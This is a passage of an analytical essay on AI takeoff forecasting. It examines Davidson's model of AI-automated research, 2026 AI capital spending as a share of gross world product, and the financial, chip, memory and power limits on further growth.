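2. By the time AGI arrives, the easier discoveries have gone and a doubling takes 100 times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years.
3. Developers train the AGI with 10^32 FLOP over four months, then use a tenth of the same computing power to run copies of it as researchers.
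4. Each copy needs 10^16 FLOP a second to work as fast as a person, so they can run about 100 million copies.

Dividing 4 million researcher-years by 100 million researchers gives 0.04 years, or about two weeks. Davidson writes "~1 months", but either would be far faster than today's progress. The 100 million AI researchers would be nearly three times the number of people a 1% labour cap allows, and developers could have them as soon as training finished, without recruiting anyone. Davidson considers most of these assumptions conservative and guesses that AI could have a further 60-fold advantage in research because it can think faster, never sleeps, and can consist entirely of copies of the best researcher.

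He also says that his simulations leave out the compute that experiments need. This matters much more for AI labour than for human labour. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines how fast research could go with unlimited labour and a fixed amount of compute. In its example, with ρ at −0.2, progress can reach at most about 32 times its starting speed. The formula for F above gives the same ceiling and shows how strongly it depends on ρ. The table keeps compute fixed and λ at 1.

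| ρ | Speed with 10 times the labour | Speed with 5,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 14 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 29 | 1,024 |

The middle column of speeds is for 100 million AI researchers compared with 20,000 people. The choice of ρ hardly matters for a tenfold increase in labour, which is about what human recruitment might achieve in a decade, but for AI labour it determines whether research speeds up fourfold or almost thirtyfold. Data from periods when research grew by hiring people therefore can't reliably show what would happen if AI supplied thousands of times more labour. These figures show only the effect of adding labour, although compute would also grow in the years before AGI.

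When research steps have to be done in order, one AI researcher that thinks a thousand times as fast as a human could finish the reasoning sooner than a thousand that work at human speed. It would still have to wait for a training run to finish or a factory to make a test chip. AI is therefore likely to speed up software research more than chip research, as long as the software experiments are small.

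AI research labour also differs from human labour in that better algorithms increase its supply. Suppose 1,000 AI researchers double the world's cumulative software research in a year. If r is 1.25, algorithms become 2.4 times as efficient, so the same chips can run 2,400 researchers. The next doubling takes twice as much work, but the larger workforce finishes it in ten months. If r is 0.8, the chips can run only 1,740 researchers, and the next doubling takes almost 14 months. Progress on a fixed stock of chips therefore accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when it is below 1. With the stepping-on-toes effect, progress accelerates only if r times λ is above 1.

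Davidson's central estimate of r, 1.25, is only slightly above that threshold and depends heavily on a judgement. His data on image recognition imply a value of 2.5, which he halves because progress in that field is easy to measure and researchers would probably improve more slowly at training something new. Had he divided by three, his estimate would imply that software progress slows down on a fixed stock of chips. His range for r runs from 0.8 to 5, and he puts the chance of a self-accelerating phase at about 65%. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* also calls the returns to research crucial to the dynamics of growth.

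Developers' spending in 2026 gives some idea of how much AI labour they could already run. Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of the year. If a tenth of that went to running AI systems that do research, it would buy almost 300 million hours on H100s at $2 an hour. Each chip performs roughly as many calculations per second as a human brain, so this is as much computation as 300,000 brains perform in six months of full-time work. If each AI system instead needed the 10^16 FLOP a second that Davidson assumes for AGI, the same spending would run 30,000 of them for those hours. Both numbers exceed his estimate of how many good AI researchers there were in the world in 2022.

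But a system that performs as many calculations as a brain can't necessarily do a researcher's job. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's researchers were rapidly increasing their spending on coding agents. That growth shows that they find the agents useful, but it doesn't measure how much faster their research has become. If researchers already have more ideas than they have chips to test them on, agents that write code ten times as fast may mostly lengthen the queue for experiments.

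Davidson proposes measuring AI's contribution by the number of remote human workers who would add the same value. This measure allows for people and AI doing different parts of the work, but it can make the effect on progress look larger than it is. Suppose a laboratory's researchers get results 1.5 times as fast with AI as without it, using the same compute. If λ is 0.7, and ignoring the limits that compute imposes, the laboratory would have needed 78% more researchers to reach that speed without AI, so it could truthfully report that AI had added the equivalent of 78% more staff even though its research was only 50% faster.

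## What AI spending amounts to in 2026

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta expect to invest between $720 billion and $740 billion in 2026, mostly in AI. OpenAI and Anthropic will probably spend about a tenth as much on compute. These figures measure different things, though either could be mistaken for the size of AI spending. Neither measures what Davidson's 10% cap covers.

### Spending from 2024 to 2027

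The International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast in October 2026 that GWP would pass $128 trillion that year, according to Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026). The IMF's April *Statistical Appendix* (2026) had forecast $126.3 trillion for 2026 and $131.9 trillion for 2027, after $111.6 trillion in 2024 and $118.2 trillion in 2025. Raising the 2027 forecast in line with October's increase for 2026 gives about $134 trillion. $100 billion is a little under 0.08% of GWP in 2026.

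Capital expenditure is what a company spends on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent just over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 84% of what they spent in all of 2024. That implies a 2024 total of about $250 billion. Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost* (2026) gives $410 billion for 2025.

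TrendForce, a market research firm, follows the same four cloud companies, Oracle, and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. It expects the nine companies' capital expenditure to rise by 106% in 2026, to $957 billion, and by another 60% in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

Chip sales are a narrower measure. Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data-centre products in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). For the same quarter of 2025, NVIDIA (2025) reported $51.2 billion, 66% more than a year earlier. The annual rates in the table are these quarterly figures multiplied by four.

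According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024 and $17 billion in 2025, and has commitments of about $50 billion for 2026. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on infrastructure in 2025 and $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. Its total for 2026 would be $18 billion if spending stayed level in the second half, or $28 billion if it rose as steeply as it did in the second half of 2025.

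| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GWP | $111.6 trillion | $118.2 trillion | $128 trillion | about $134 trillion | IMF, Voronoi |
| Capital expenditure of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta | $250 billion (0.22%) | $410 billion (0.35%) | $720–740 billion (0.57%) | about $1 trillion (0.75%) | Fitzgerald, Mint |
| Capital expenditure of nine cloud companies | – | $465 billion (0.39%) | $957 billion (0.75%) | $1.5 trillion (1.1%) | Telecompaper |
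| Nvidia's data-centre sales, August–October at an annual rate | $123 billion (0.11%) | $205 billion (0.17%) | $430 billion (0.34%) | – | NVIDIA, Tom's Hardware |
| Compute spending of OpenAI and Anthropic | $7 billion, OpenAI only (0.01%) | $24 billion (0.02%) | $68–78 billion (0.06%) | – | Epoch AI, press reports, Anthropic's prospectus |

The four American companies' spending comes to about 2.2% of US GDP, although they build some of their data centres abroad. The Apollo programme cost 0.4% of GDP in its peak year. Even if only half of the companies' spending is for AI, they are already devoting more than twice as large a share of GDP to it as the government devoted to Apollo.

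Capital expenditure is growing much faster at some companies than at others. Fitzgerald reports that in the third quarter it was up 118% on a year earlier at Amazon, 114% at Alphabet and 80% at Meta, while his totals imply only about 30% for Microsoft. In October, Microsoft lowered its 2026 forecast from $175 billion to $170 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity to it.

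None of the four has given a spending total for 2027. Their descriptions range from "increase significantly" to "meaningfully more", and Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend $1 trillion between them unless the industry deliberately slows down. According to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), Bank of America's estimate for the big cloud companies goes up to $1.163 trillion. That would be about 0.87% of GWP.

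Nvidia's orders from its suppliers give another indication. It has committed to buying $203 billion of supplies and manufacturing capacity for its next financial year (February 2027 to January 2028). Nvidia's production costs are about a quarter of its revenue. If that continues, products made with these supplies would sell for about $800 billion, compared with the whole company's current revenue of $463 billion a year. This is a rough guide, because Nvidia could still order more or store some of the supplies.

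### What the measures include and leave out

Some capital expenditure is unrelated to AI. Of the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter, $51.1 billion (65%, though Fitzgerald gives 73%) went to its cloud business, Amazon Web Services. Most of the rest presumably paid for warehouses and deliveries. The cloud business also runs ordinary websites and databases, and Amazon says demand for those services rises along with AI, so it is hard to separate AI spending from other cloud spending.

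Buildings and power equipment take a large part of the remainder. In the third quarter, Alphabet put about 65% of its technical infrastructure investment into servers and networking, and 35% into data centres. If the four companies divided their 2026 spending the same way, $475 billion would go on servers and networking, or 0.37% of GWP. This estimate is probably too high, because the total includes Amazon's spending on warehouses.

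The two kinds of asset also wear out at different rates. Alphabet expects servers to last about six years and parts of its data centres up to 40. A data centre built now can house several generations of chips, so buildings' share of capital expenditure may fall after a boom. Companies also use chips bought in earlier years, so capital expenditure shows how fast a company's stock of compute is growing but not how large it is.

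Leases can cause the same chips to be counted several times. Suppose a data-centre company buys $1 billion of chips from Nvidia and leases them to Microsoft for most of their useful life, and Microsoft rents the computing power to OpenAI for $400 million a year. Nvidia reports sales of $1 billion, and the data-centre company reports capital expenditure of $1 billion. Microsoft reports roughly another $1 billion if it treats the lease as a purchase, and OpenAI reports $400 million of costs. The total is about $3.4 billion for $1 billion of chips. The rows of the table overlap heavily for the same reason, so adding them together would not give a meaningful total.

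Tallies differ in how they treat leases. Fitzgerald includes finance leases, which resemble purchases on credit, and counts more than $515 billion for the first nine months of 2026. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), a Turkish tally of purchases of property and equipment, counts $496.7 billion for the same companies and period. The difference of about 4% is small compared with the other uncertainties.

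Leases can also hide spending for years. Meta has a 20% stake in data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will start leasing the finished buildings in 2028 and 2029. Until then, at least 80% of the construction cost will stay out of Meta's capital expenditure. Fitzgerald isn't sure whether the other 20% will be included.

Spending by the biggest cloud companies is becoming a less complete measure of AI investment. These companies bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products in the latest quarter, while smaller AI cloud providers, industrial companies and other businesses bought $47.5 billion. Sales to the second group nearly tripled in a year, and its share of the total rose from 31% to 44%. Some buyers in the second group lease capacity to the biggest cloud companies, so part of the spending still appears in those companies' accounts.

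Nvidia's sales figures exclude spending on buildings, but they also leave out other companies' chips. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, and Google has begun selling its own to outside customers. Nvidia's data-centre sales also include networking equipment and ordinary processors, so not all of them are for AI chips.

How much computing power a dollar buys depends partly on Nvidia's profit margin. The company keeps 74.8% of its revenue after production costs, so the data-centre products it sells for $430 billion cost it about $108 billion to produce. If competition reduced that margin to 50%, the same products would sell for about half as much, and spending on them as a share of GWP would fall by about half with no loss of computing power.

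Prices can also rise. Meta raised its 2026 forecast in April partly because components had become more expensive, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* (2026). Mint reports that a shortage had sharply raised memory chip prices. Some of the increase in spending since 2025 has therefore gone to higher component prices, so the growth in dollars overstates the growth in compute.

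The laboratories' compute spending is mostly rent. If a year's rent is 40% of the value of the chips, as in the earlier examples, $73 billion would pay for the use of about $180 billion of hardware. The true amount is smaller, because the laboratories' bills also cover electricity, buildings and the cloud companies' profits. Compute isn't their only expense. OpenAI's total costs in 2025 were $34 billion, twice its estimated compute spending. Google and Meta develop leading models on their own chips, so their spending belongs in this row too, but neither publishes it separately.

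Chinese spending is harder to measure. TrendForce's total for nine companies is about $230 billion higher than the four American companies' combined forecasts. If TrendForce counts those four in the same way, Oracle and the four Chinese companies account for the difference. American export rules prevent Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips, but LaC News24 notes that they can still use them remotely, in which case the chips appear in the data centre owner's accounts. None of these totals covers governments' own spending on computing centres or military systems, some of which is secret.

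The choice of GWP estimate matters less, as long as it uses market exchange rates. The World Bank's estimate for 2025, in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World* (2026), differs from the IMF's by about 0.1%. Some economists compare economies at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. Using it would raise the IMF's April forecast of GWP for 2026 to $222.8 trillion and reduce the four companies' share from 0.57% to 0.33%. Market rates are more suitable here because companies buy chips on a world market.

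### The measure closest to the 10% cap

The Full Takeoff Model doesn't separate AI compute from other compute. Davidson's starting figure of $550 billion was the revenue of the whole semiconductor industry, including chips for phones and cars. Total chip sales are therefore the closest measure to his cap. Capital expenditure is a poor substitute because it includes buildings and power, which don't belong under the cap. Davidson set the cap well below the wage share partly because running AI has these and other costs besides chips.

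The $550 billion can be roughly updated by subtracting the $20 billion or so that Davidson estimated for AI chips, which leaves $530 billion for everything else. If the rest of the industry's revenue hasn't changed since 2022, adding Nvidia's current revenue of $430 billion gives about $960 billion a year, or 0.75% of GWP. This could easily be too low, because it leaves out the rise in memory prices and other companies' AI chips. It could also be too high, because sales of other chips may have fallen and Nvidia's revenue includes cables, cooling equipment and other parts that aren't chips.

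| | 2022 | Late 2026 | Cap as a multiple in 2022 | Cap as a multiple in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All chips | $550 billion (0.54% of GWP) | about $960 billion (0.75%) | 19 | 13 |
| AI chips (Nvidia only in 2026) | $20 billion (0.02%) | $430 billion (0.34%) | about 500 | 30 |

Spending on AI chips has risen much of the way to the cap in four years, but spending on all chips, the measure Davidson intended, has moved much less of the way. Comparing AI spending with the cap also exaggerates how much the world's total spending on compute could still grow, because the cap includes chips for phones, laptops and cars.

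The two measures are converging as AI chips make up a growing share of total chip sales, rising from 4% to about 45% on these figures. If total chip sales stayed the same, AI chip sales could only slightly more than double, even if AI chips replaced every other kind. After that, they could grow no faster than the industry as a whole.

Nvidia's sales are the better guide for updating the model's estimate of how much larger a single training run could become, because that estimate counts only separate GPUs. An update based on current spending should therefore leave out most other chips, even though the 10% cap on world spending includes them.

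### How earlier forecasts compare

In his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner projected total AI investment of about $500 billion in 2026, possibly more than $1 trillion in 2027, $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030. The table compares his figure for 2026 with the assumptions of Davidson and Cotra. Davidson's 22% is a continuous growth rate, equivalent to about 25% a year, so spending grows by a factor of 2.4 over four years.

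| Forecast | Projected | Actual | Actual divided by projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 22% continuous growth, applied to AI chips from $20 billion in 2022 | $48 billion in 2026 | $430 billion, Nvidia alone | 9 |
| Davidson's 22% continuous growth, applied to all chips from $550 billion in 2022 | $1.3 trillion in 2026 | about $960 billion | 0.7 |
| Cotra's cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | about $0.6 billion | 0.6 |
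| Aschenbrenner's total AI investment | $500 billion in 2026 | $480–720 billion | 1.0–1.4 |

Davidson's result depends on what the 22% is applied to. He meant it for all compute, and only after wake-up, so the first row isn't his forecast. That row applies his growth rate to AI chip sales, which gives $48 billion, about a ninth of what Nvidia alone now sells. On the measure he intended, growth since 2022 may have been slower than 22%, though a large enough increase in sales of memory and other chips would reverse that conclusion.

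The 22% was also a guess about output, while sales can rise through higher prices alone. But profit margins don't explain the whole gap, because Nvidia's production costs alone, at $108 billion, are more than five times the $20 billion that Davidson gave for the entire AI chip market. That difference implies a continuous growth rate of at least 42%, or about 52% a year. AI chip production could grow that quickly partly because it started as a tiny part of a large industry and could use manufacturing capacity that would otherwise have made something else. The model includes a similar shift, but in the share of compute that goes to the largest training run.

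Investors also seem to have reacted earlier than in Davidson's model, which places wake-up at the point where AI can readily perform 6% of cognitive tasks. Nobody has measured whether AI has reached that point, but Nvidia's data-centre sales more than doubled in the past year, which looks much more like the period after wake-up than before it. Either AI has already passed 6%, or investors acted because they expected it to. If they acted on expectation, that would be a problem for any model that ties investment to what AI can already do.

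Cotra's forecast in Bio Anchors for the largest training run in 2025 was within a factor of two, but a single run is a small part of AI spending. Her forecast for the largest run in 2026 is about $1.4 billion, while the four big American companies are investing roughly 500 times as much. Using Bio Anchors to forecast total AI investment would therefore have produced a large underestimate.

Cotra assumed that the cost of the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, which now looks slow. OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending in 2026, which would also triple the cost of its largest run if that run kept the same share of the budget. But that share can fall, as it probably did between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, so Cotra's projection could still be about right for single runs while total spending grows much faster.

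Wall Street's forecasts have done worse than the AI researchers' over shorter periods. *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates* (2026), a Barron's article carried by Mint, compares more than a decade of analysts' estimates for Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Analysts had raised their estimates of the companies' 2027 capital expenditure by an average of 183% since first making them, compared with a typical revision of 33% over the previous decade. They had raised their estimate for Alphabet from $82 billion to $301 billion.

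Morgan Stanley's estimate that technology companies would spend $2.9 trillion on data-centre infrastructure between 2025 and 2028 may need a similar correction. The four American companies account for $1.14 trillion of capital expenditure in 2025 and 2026. If they spend $1 trillion in 2027, about $760 billion of the estimate will remain for 2028, before counting any other company. Some of their spending falls outside Morgan Stanley's definition, but the estimate still looks low unless investment falls sharply in 2028.

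The companies' own forecasts rose during 2026 too. Fitzgerald put the total for the four at a little over $640 billion in January, including an estimate for Microsoft, and at $720–745 billion in July. The October range of $720–740 billion was the first decrease, and a small one. Three-quarters of the year had passed by then, so there was little room for another large revision.

Aschenbrenner came closest, although the comparison requires estimating how much capital expenditure is for AI. If half to three-quarters of the nine cloud companies' $957 billion is for AI, AI investment in 2026 would be between $480 billion and $720 billion. Smaller cloud providers would add to this, so his forecast of $500 billion was probably somewhat low. Applying the same fractions to TrendForce's 2027 forecast gives between $770 billion and $1.15 trillion, which is consistent with his figure for that year.

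The later part of his projection would be harder to meet. To reach $2 trillion in 2028, AI investment would have to grow by 74% that year even if it had reached the top of the 2027 range, whereas TrendForce expects the nine companies' spending to grow by 60% in 2027. Investment would then have to quadruple to $8 trillion by 2030. If GWP grows as the IMF expects, $8 trillion would be about 5% of it, half of Davidson's cap, and would pay for buildings and power as well as chips.

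## What limits spending before a cap is reached

With GWP at $128 trillion, 1% is about $1.3 trillion a year, 3% is $3.8 trillion and Davidson's cap of 10% is $12.8 trillion. AI spending in 2026 is about 0.75% of GWP on the broadest measure in the previous section. Before spending reaches any of these levels, buyers could run out of money or suppliers could run out of chips and electricity. Governments and AI companies could also decide to stop earlier.

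### Cash flow and borrowing

The big cloud companies paid for most of the boom out of operating cash flow, the cash a business brings in before it invests anything. Epoch AI compared the operating cash flow and capital expenditure of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Capital expenditure grew about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. If both trends continued, capital expenditure would equal operating cash flow by about the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI presented this as an extrapolation, not a forecast.

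The prediction was about right. Fitzgerald reports that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all spent more than they brought in that quarter. CFi.CN's *AI基建狂飙推高资本开支 自由现金流承压但收入增速亮眼* (2026) puts the combined shortfall of the four largest cloud companies at $25 billion, after their capital expenditure rose 108% in a year and their operating cash flow only 10%. On Epoch AI's trends, Alphabet would have reached that point in early 2027 and Meta in the third quarter of that year, so both were early. Alphabet's quarter was unusually bad, though, because it paid a European fine and built up a stock of its own chips to sell.

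The companies are all still profitable, partly because accountants spread the cost of a chip over its life. In *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, Phillips (2026) notes that Meta still has $82 billion in cash and securities, but concludes that the boom now depends on investors' willingness to fund it. Meta's shares fell 7% the day after it reported those results. In *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, Brill (2026), who runs a bond business at the fund manager Invesco, suggests that credit may determine the pace of AI.

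The companies have already borrowed a lot. Reuters' *Big Tech drives US corporate bond sales to annual record high* reports that the same five sold $371 billion of bonds between January and early November 2026, a fifth of all bonds issued by American companies with good credit ratings. The rating agency Fitch, which counts fewer of these bonds, puts the total at $277 billion, according to *KI-Anleihen*. By Fitch's count, the companies sold $108 billion in 2025 and less than $50 billion a year before that.

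They have also promised to spend much more than they have borrowed. Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* reports that Moody's, another rating agency, estimated the five had $770 billion of debt in mid-2026 and a further $2.8 trillion of commitments, most of which don't count as debt. About $1 trillion of the commitments was for data-centre leases that hadn't started. These commitments make a sudden fall in spending less likely in the short run, but leave the companies less room to borrow later.

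Moody's estimates that the five companies and CoreWeave, a smaller AI cloud provider, brought in nearly $650 billion over the past year (*Samsung Electronics, SK hynix to maintain strong earnings*, Korea Times, 2026). If they invested all of it and sold bonds to cover 35% of their total spending, the share that Goldman Sachs expects for 2027, they could spend roughly $1 trillion a year, or 0.8% of GWP. The table shows how long they would take to reach higher shares of GWP if it grows 5% a year in dollars.

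| Growth of operating cash flow | Years to 1% of GWP | Years to 3% | Years to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% a year (Epoch AI's trend) | 1.6 | 8.5 | 16 |
| 10% a year (third quarter of 2026) | 5 | 27 | 51 |

Other companies and governments also invest in AI, so these times overstate how long the world as a whole would take. They still suggest that the six companies can't get close to 10% in the next decade under these conditions. To do so, they would need AI to make their cash flow grow much faster, or investors to supply far more of the money.

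The bond market is the tighter of the two sources. If spending is 1% of GWP, funding 35% of it with bonds would take about $450 billion a year. JPMorgan expects companies to raise that amount for AI from high-grade bonds in 2027, and its analysts think debt markets are approaching their limits at that scale, according to Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Sees $450 Billion AI Debt Blitz in 2027 Before Plateau*. At 3% of GWP, the same proportion would be $1.3 trillion a year. All American companies with good credit ratings had together issued $1.88 trillion of bonds by early November, already a record. Shareholders would therefore have to provide a larger part of the money, as Alphabet's did when it raised $85 billion from them in 2026.

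### The revenue that would justify the spending

Investors will only keep paying if they expect to get their money back. Suppose that chips last four years and that their owners want a return of 10% a year. If r is the return and n the lifetime in years, each dollar of chips has to earn

$$\frac{r}{1-(1+r)^{-n}}$$

a year, which is 31.5 cents here. If the world buys $1.28 trillion of chips every year, it will eventually have four years' purchases in use, and together they have to earn $1.6 trillion a year.

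This is only what the chip owners need. Customers also have to pay for buildings, electricity, staff, research and the AI developers' profits. The table assumes that half of what customers pay reaches the chip owners.

| Chip purchases, share of GWP | Purchases a year | Chip owners' income | Customers' payments | Payments as a share of GWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.3 trillion | $1.6 trillion | $3.2 trillion | 2.5% |
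| 3% | $3.8 trillion | $4.8 trillion | $9.7 trillion | 7.6% |
| 10% | $12.8 trillion | $16 trillion | $32 trillion | 25% |

The results depend little on how long chips last. If they last six years instead of four (Alphabet expects about six from its servers), each dollar of chips needs to earn only 23 cents a year. But six years' purchases are then in use at once, so the income chip owners need at 1% of GWP rises slightly, to $1.8 trillion. Requiring a 15% return on four-year chips has about the same effect. The assumption that half of what customers pay reaches chip owners matters much more. If three-quarters did, customers would have to pay $2.2 trillion at 1% of GWP instead of $3.2 trillion.

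Anthropic's prospectus implies revenue, probably unaudited, of about $16 billion in the first half of 2026, or $32 billion at an annual rate. Customers would have to pay a hundred times as much to support spending 1% of GWP on chips, and three hundred times as much to support 3%. Anthropic was growing very fast, so its revenue is higher by now, and it is only one of several developers. Google Cloud's quarterly revenue, also unaudited, had doubled in a year to $30.7 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Capital Spending Outruns Cash Flow as Intel Faces Supply Limits* (2026). Part of that revenue has nothing to do with AI, and adding it to the developers' revenue would count some money twice, because Google rents computing power to developers.

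Companies can recover some of their investment without selling AI. Meta can use AI to sell more advertising, and a company that automates its own work saves on wages. Even with these gains, spending 3% of GWP would require AI to be worth several trillion dollars a year to the people paying for it.

At a given level of spending, chip owners need less revenue if spending has been growing quickly than if it has been flat. If purchases had doubled every year before reaching $1.28 trillion, the owners would have few older chips to pay for and would need only $760 billion a year. If purchases then stayed at $1.28 trillion, the revenue needed would rise over the next three years to $1.6 trillion a year. Revenue must therefore keep growing quickly for some time after spending stops growing, and investors who judge the boom by its first years will underestimate the revenue eventually needed.

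Higher interest rates make less difference. In November, Meta sold a 30-year bond at 2.2 percentage points above the US government's borrowing rate, a gap about 0.9 points wider than in April. Adding 0.9 points to the required return raises the annual cost of a chip that lasts four years by only 2%, because most of that cost is depreciation, and raises the annual cost of a building that lasts 20 years by about 6%. If credit stops the boom, it will probably be because lenders refuse to lend more, not because the companies can't afford the interest.

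### Chips, memory and power

Davidson expected supply to be the main limit after wake-up. In his *Takeoff speeds report*, he says that the world's computing power will depend on how quickly it can design and make better chips, not on willingness to pay. His growth rate for spending, 22% a year, is an average of three rough guesses:

- TSMC's revenue grew 14% a year from 2011 to 2021 and 29% a year from 2019 to 2021, which he took to suggest 15–30%.
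- Munitions production mostly grew 20–45% a year in countries fighting the Second World War. He lowered this to 20–30%, because those countries could refit existing factories and chip factories are much more complicated.
- A chip factory takes two to five years to build. If the number of factories doubles in that time, it grows 14–35% a year. He thought this was optimistic and used 10–25%.

He would be surprised by a rate below 10% or above 40%. He was cautious about TSMC partly because its workforce grew only 8% a year, and he doubted that output could grow 30% a year for long without faster hiring. The table applies his central rate and the two extremes to all chip sales, starting from the 0.75% of GWP estimated in the previous section. It assumes that chip prices stay the same and GWP grows 3% a year.

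| Growth of chip production (continuous) | Years to 1% of GWP | Years to 3% | Years to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 20 | 37 |
| 22% | 1.5 | 7 | 14 |
| 40% | 0.8 | 4 | 7 |

At 22%, chip makers would take about as long to reach 3% of GWP as the big cloud companies would on their faster cash-flow trend. The match is a coincidence, but it means neither limit obviously comes first.

Supply shortages were already limiting spending in 2026. Sean Hwang of Moody's said that the big cloud companies would have invested more if Samsung and SK hynix, the two big Korean memory manufacturers, could have supplied as much memory as they wanted. Key4biz reports that customers have already reserved almost all the memory for AI systems that manufacturers will make in 2027 and 2028. Intel also said that shortages of memory and packaging (the step that assembles finished chips) had limited its shipments.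 These shortages make it hard to infer how much companies are willing to spend from how much they do spend.

Data centres also need electricity. JPMorgan expects the industry to build 151 gigawatts of capacity between 2027 and 2031 for $7 trillion, or $46 billion per gigawatt. S&P Global (2026) estimates $25–30 billion per gigawatt, based on costs in September 2025. The two estimates may not cover the same equipment, and chip prices have risen since September 2025. The next table uses both estimates to convert spending on whole data centres into power.

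| Spending on data centres | Capacity added a year at $46 billion per gigawatt | At $27.5 billion per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of GWP | 28 gigawatts | 47 gigawatts |
| 3% of GWP | 83 gigawatts | 140 gigawatts |
| 10% of GWP | 276 gigawatts | 465 gigawatts |

The United States uses roughly 500 gigawatts on average. At 10% of GWP, the world would add, every one or two years, data centres that could use as much electricity as the whole US. Davidson's cap covers only chips, so spending at the cap would need more power than the last row shows.

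The 28 gigawatts needed at 1% of GWP is close to JPMorgan's forecast of about 30 a year, so the bank evidently thinks the industry can manage it. Getting the electricity to the data centres is harder than generating it. A new grid connection can take years in northern Virginia and up to ten in parts of Europe, which might be longer than it takes for three generations of chips to come out. Several American projects are trying to build their own power stations instead.

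Power limits the number of chips, but spending can rise without more electricity if each gigawatt of chips becomes more expensive. JPMorgan's analysts think that by 2031 the industry may need to raise four times as much for AI chips as for the buildings and power equipment around them.

### Paying more without getting more

When factories are already running at full capacity, a buyer who offers more money gets chips that would have gone to someone else, so total spending rises without increasing the number of chips. Davidson's model leaves this out, so in the model, raising spending from 0.75% to 10% of gross world product buys 13 times as many chips.

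How far this is wrong depends on how strongly production responds to prices. Economists call the response the elasticity of supply, ε. If the price rises by 1%, production rises by ε per cent. Since spending S is price times quantity, the number of chips Q follows

$$Q \propto S^{\,\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)}$$

With an elasticity of one, a fourfold increase in spending doubles the price and doubles the number of chips.

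| Elasticity of supply | Chips when spending goes from 0.75% to 3% of GWP | Chips when it goes from 0.75% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (production fixed) | 1 times | 1 times |
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 2.4 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 3.7 times |
| 3 | 2.8 times | 7 times |
| No limit (Davidson's simplification) | 4 times | 13 times |

The table leaves out growth in GWP and improvements in chips. Even so, with an elasticity of one, reaching the 10% cap would give 0.6 orders of magnitude less compute than Davidson's simplification implies.

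The elasticity of supply depends on how much time producers have. It is close to zero over a few months, because no new factory can open, and much higher after the two to five years it takes to build one. A sudden increase in spending will therefore raise the share of GWP first and the amount of compute later. Profits from high prices help pay for the new factories. Once these open, prices may fall, and spending could then drop as a share of GWP while the number of chips keeps rising.

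Memory makers' profits show this happening. Korea Investors Service, a rating agency, expects Samsung and SK hynix to make nearly 200 trillion won ($152 billion) of operating profit in 2027 even if AI investment slows, compared with less than 50 trillion won in 2025. The two companies couldn't meet demand in 2026, so higher production is unlikely to explain most of the increase. The profit would be 0.12% of GWP, or about a sixth of what the nine largest cloud companies are investing in 2026, although Samsung and SK hynix also sell memory for phones and other products.

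If spending reaches 1% or 3% of GWP, forecasters should check how many chips the money bought before updating their forecasts of training runs.

### Railways, telecoms and war

Countries have sometimes spent a much larger share of output on one purpose than the world now spends on AI. The railway and telecoms figures in the table are rounded estimates, and those for Britain are rough because nobody measured its GDP in the 1840s.

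| Boom | Peak share of national output | Main years | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways | about 7% (1847) | 1844–50 | Share prices fell by more than half, and construction shrank |
| US telecommunications | about 1.2% (2000) | 1996–2001 | Investment fell by about half by 2003, and many companies went bankrupt |
| US military spending | 38% (1944) | 1941–45 | The war ended, and the share was below 6% by 1947 |

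Private investors paid for the railways with no guarantee of a profit, so the railways are the best evidence that private investment can go well above 1% of national output. They also show that spending can keep rising after investors lose confidence. Railway shares peaked in 1845, but construction peaked two years later, in 1847. People who bought shares in a new line paid a small deposit, and the company could demand the rest when it needed the money to build. Many investors therefore had to keep paying after the price of their shares had collapsed.

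The cloud companies' commitments could have a similar effect. By the end of September 2026, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, more than four times its planned capital expenditure for the year. If investors turned against AI in 2027, chip sales might not fall until 2028 or later, so a forecaster who looked only at spending would notice the change late.

Telecoms investment never got much above 1% of US GDP, although investors were at least as enthusiastic about it as they are about AI. AI investment has already passed that share. According to Finviz's *AI Overdrive*, Goldman Sachs analysts calculated early in 2026 that capital expenditure would take 92% of the big cloud companies' operating cash flow, a higher share than in the dot-com boom. But companies in that boom often had little income and relied heavily on debt, so today's biggest investors could survive a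 much larger loss.

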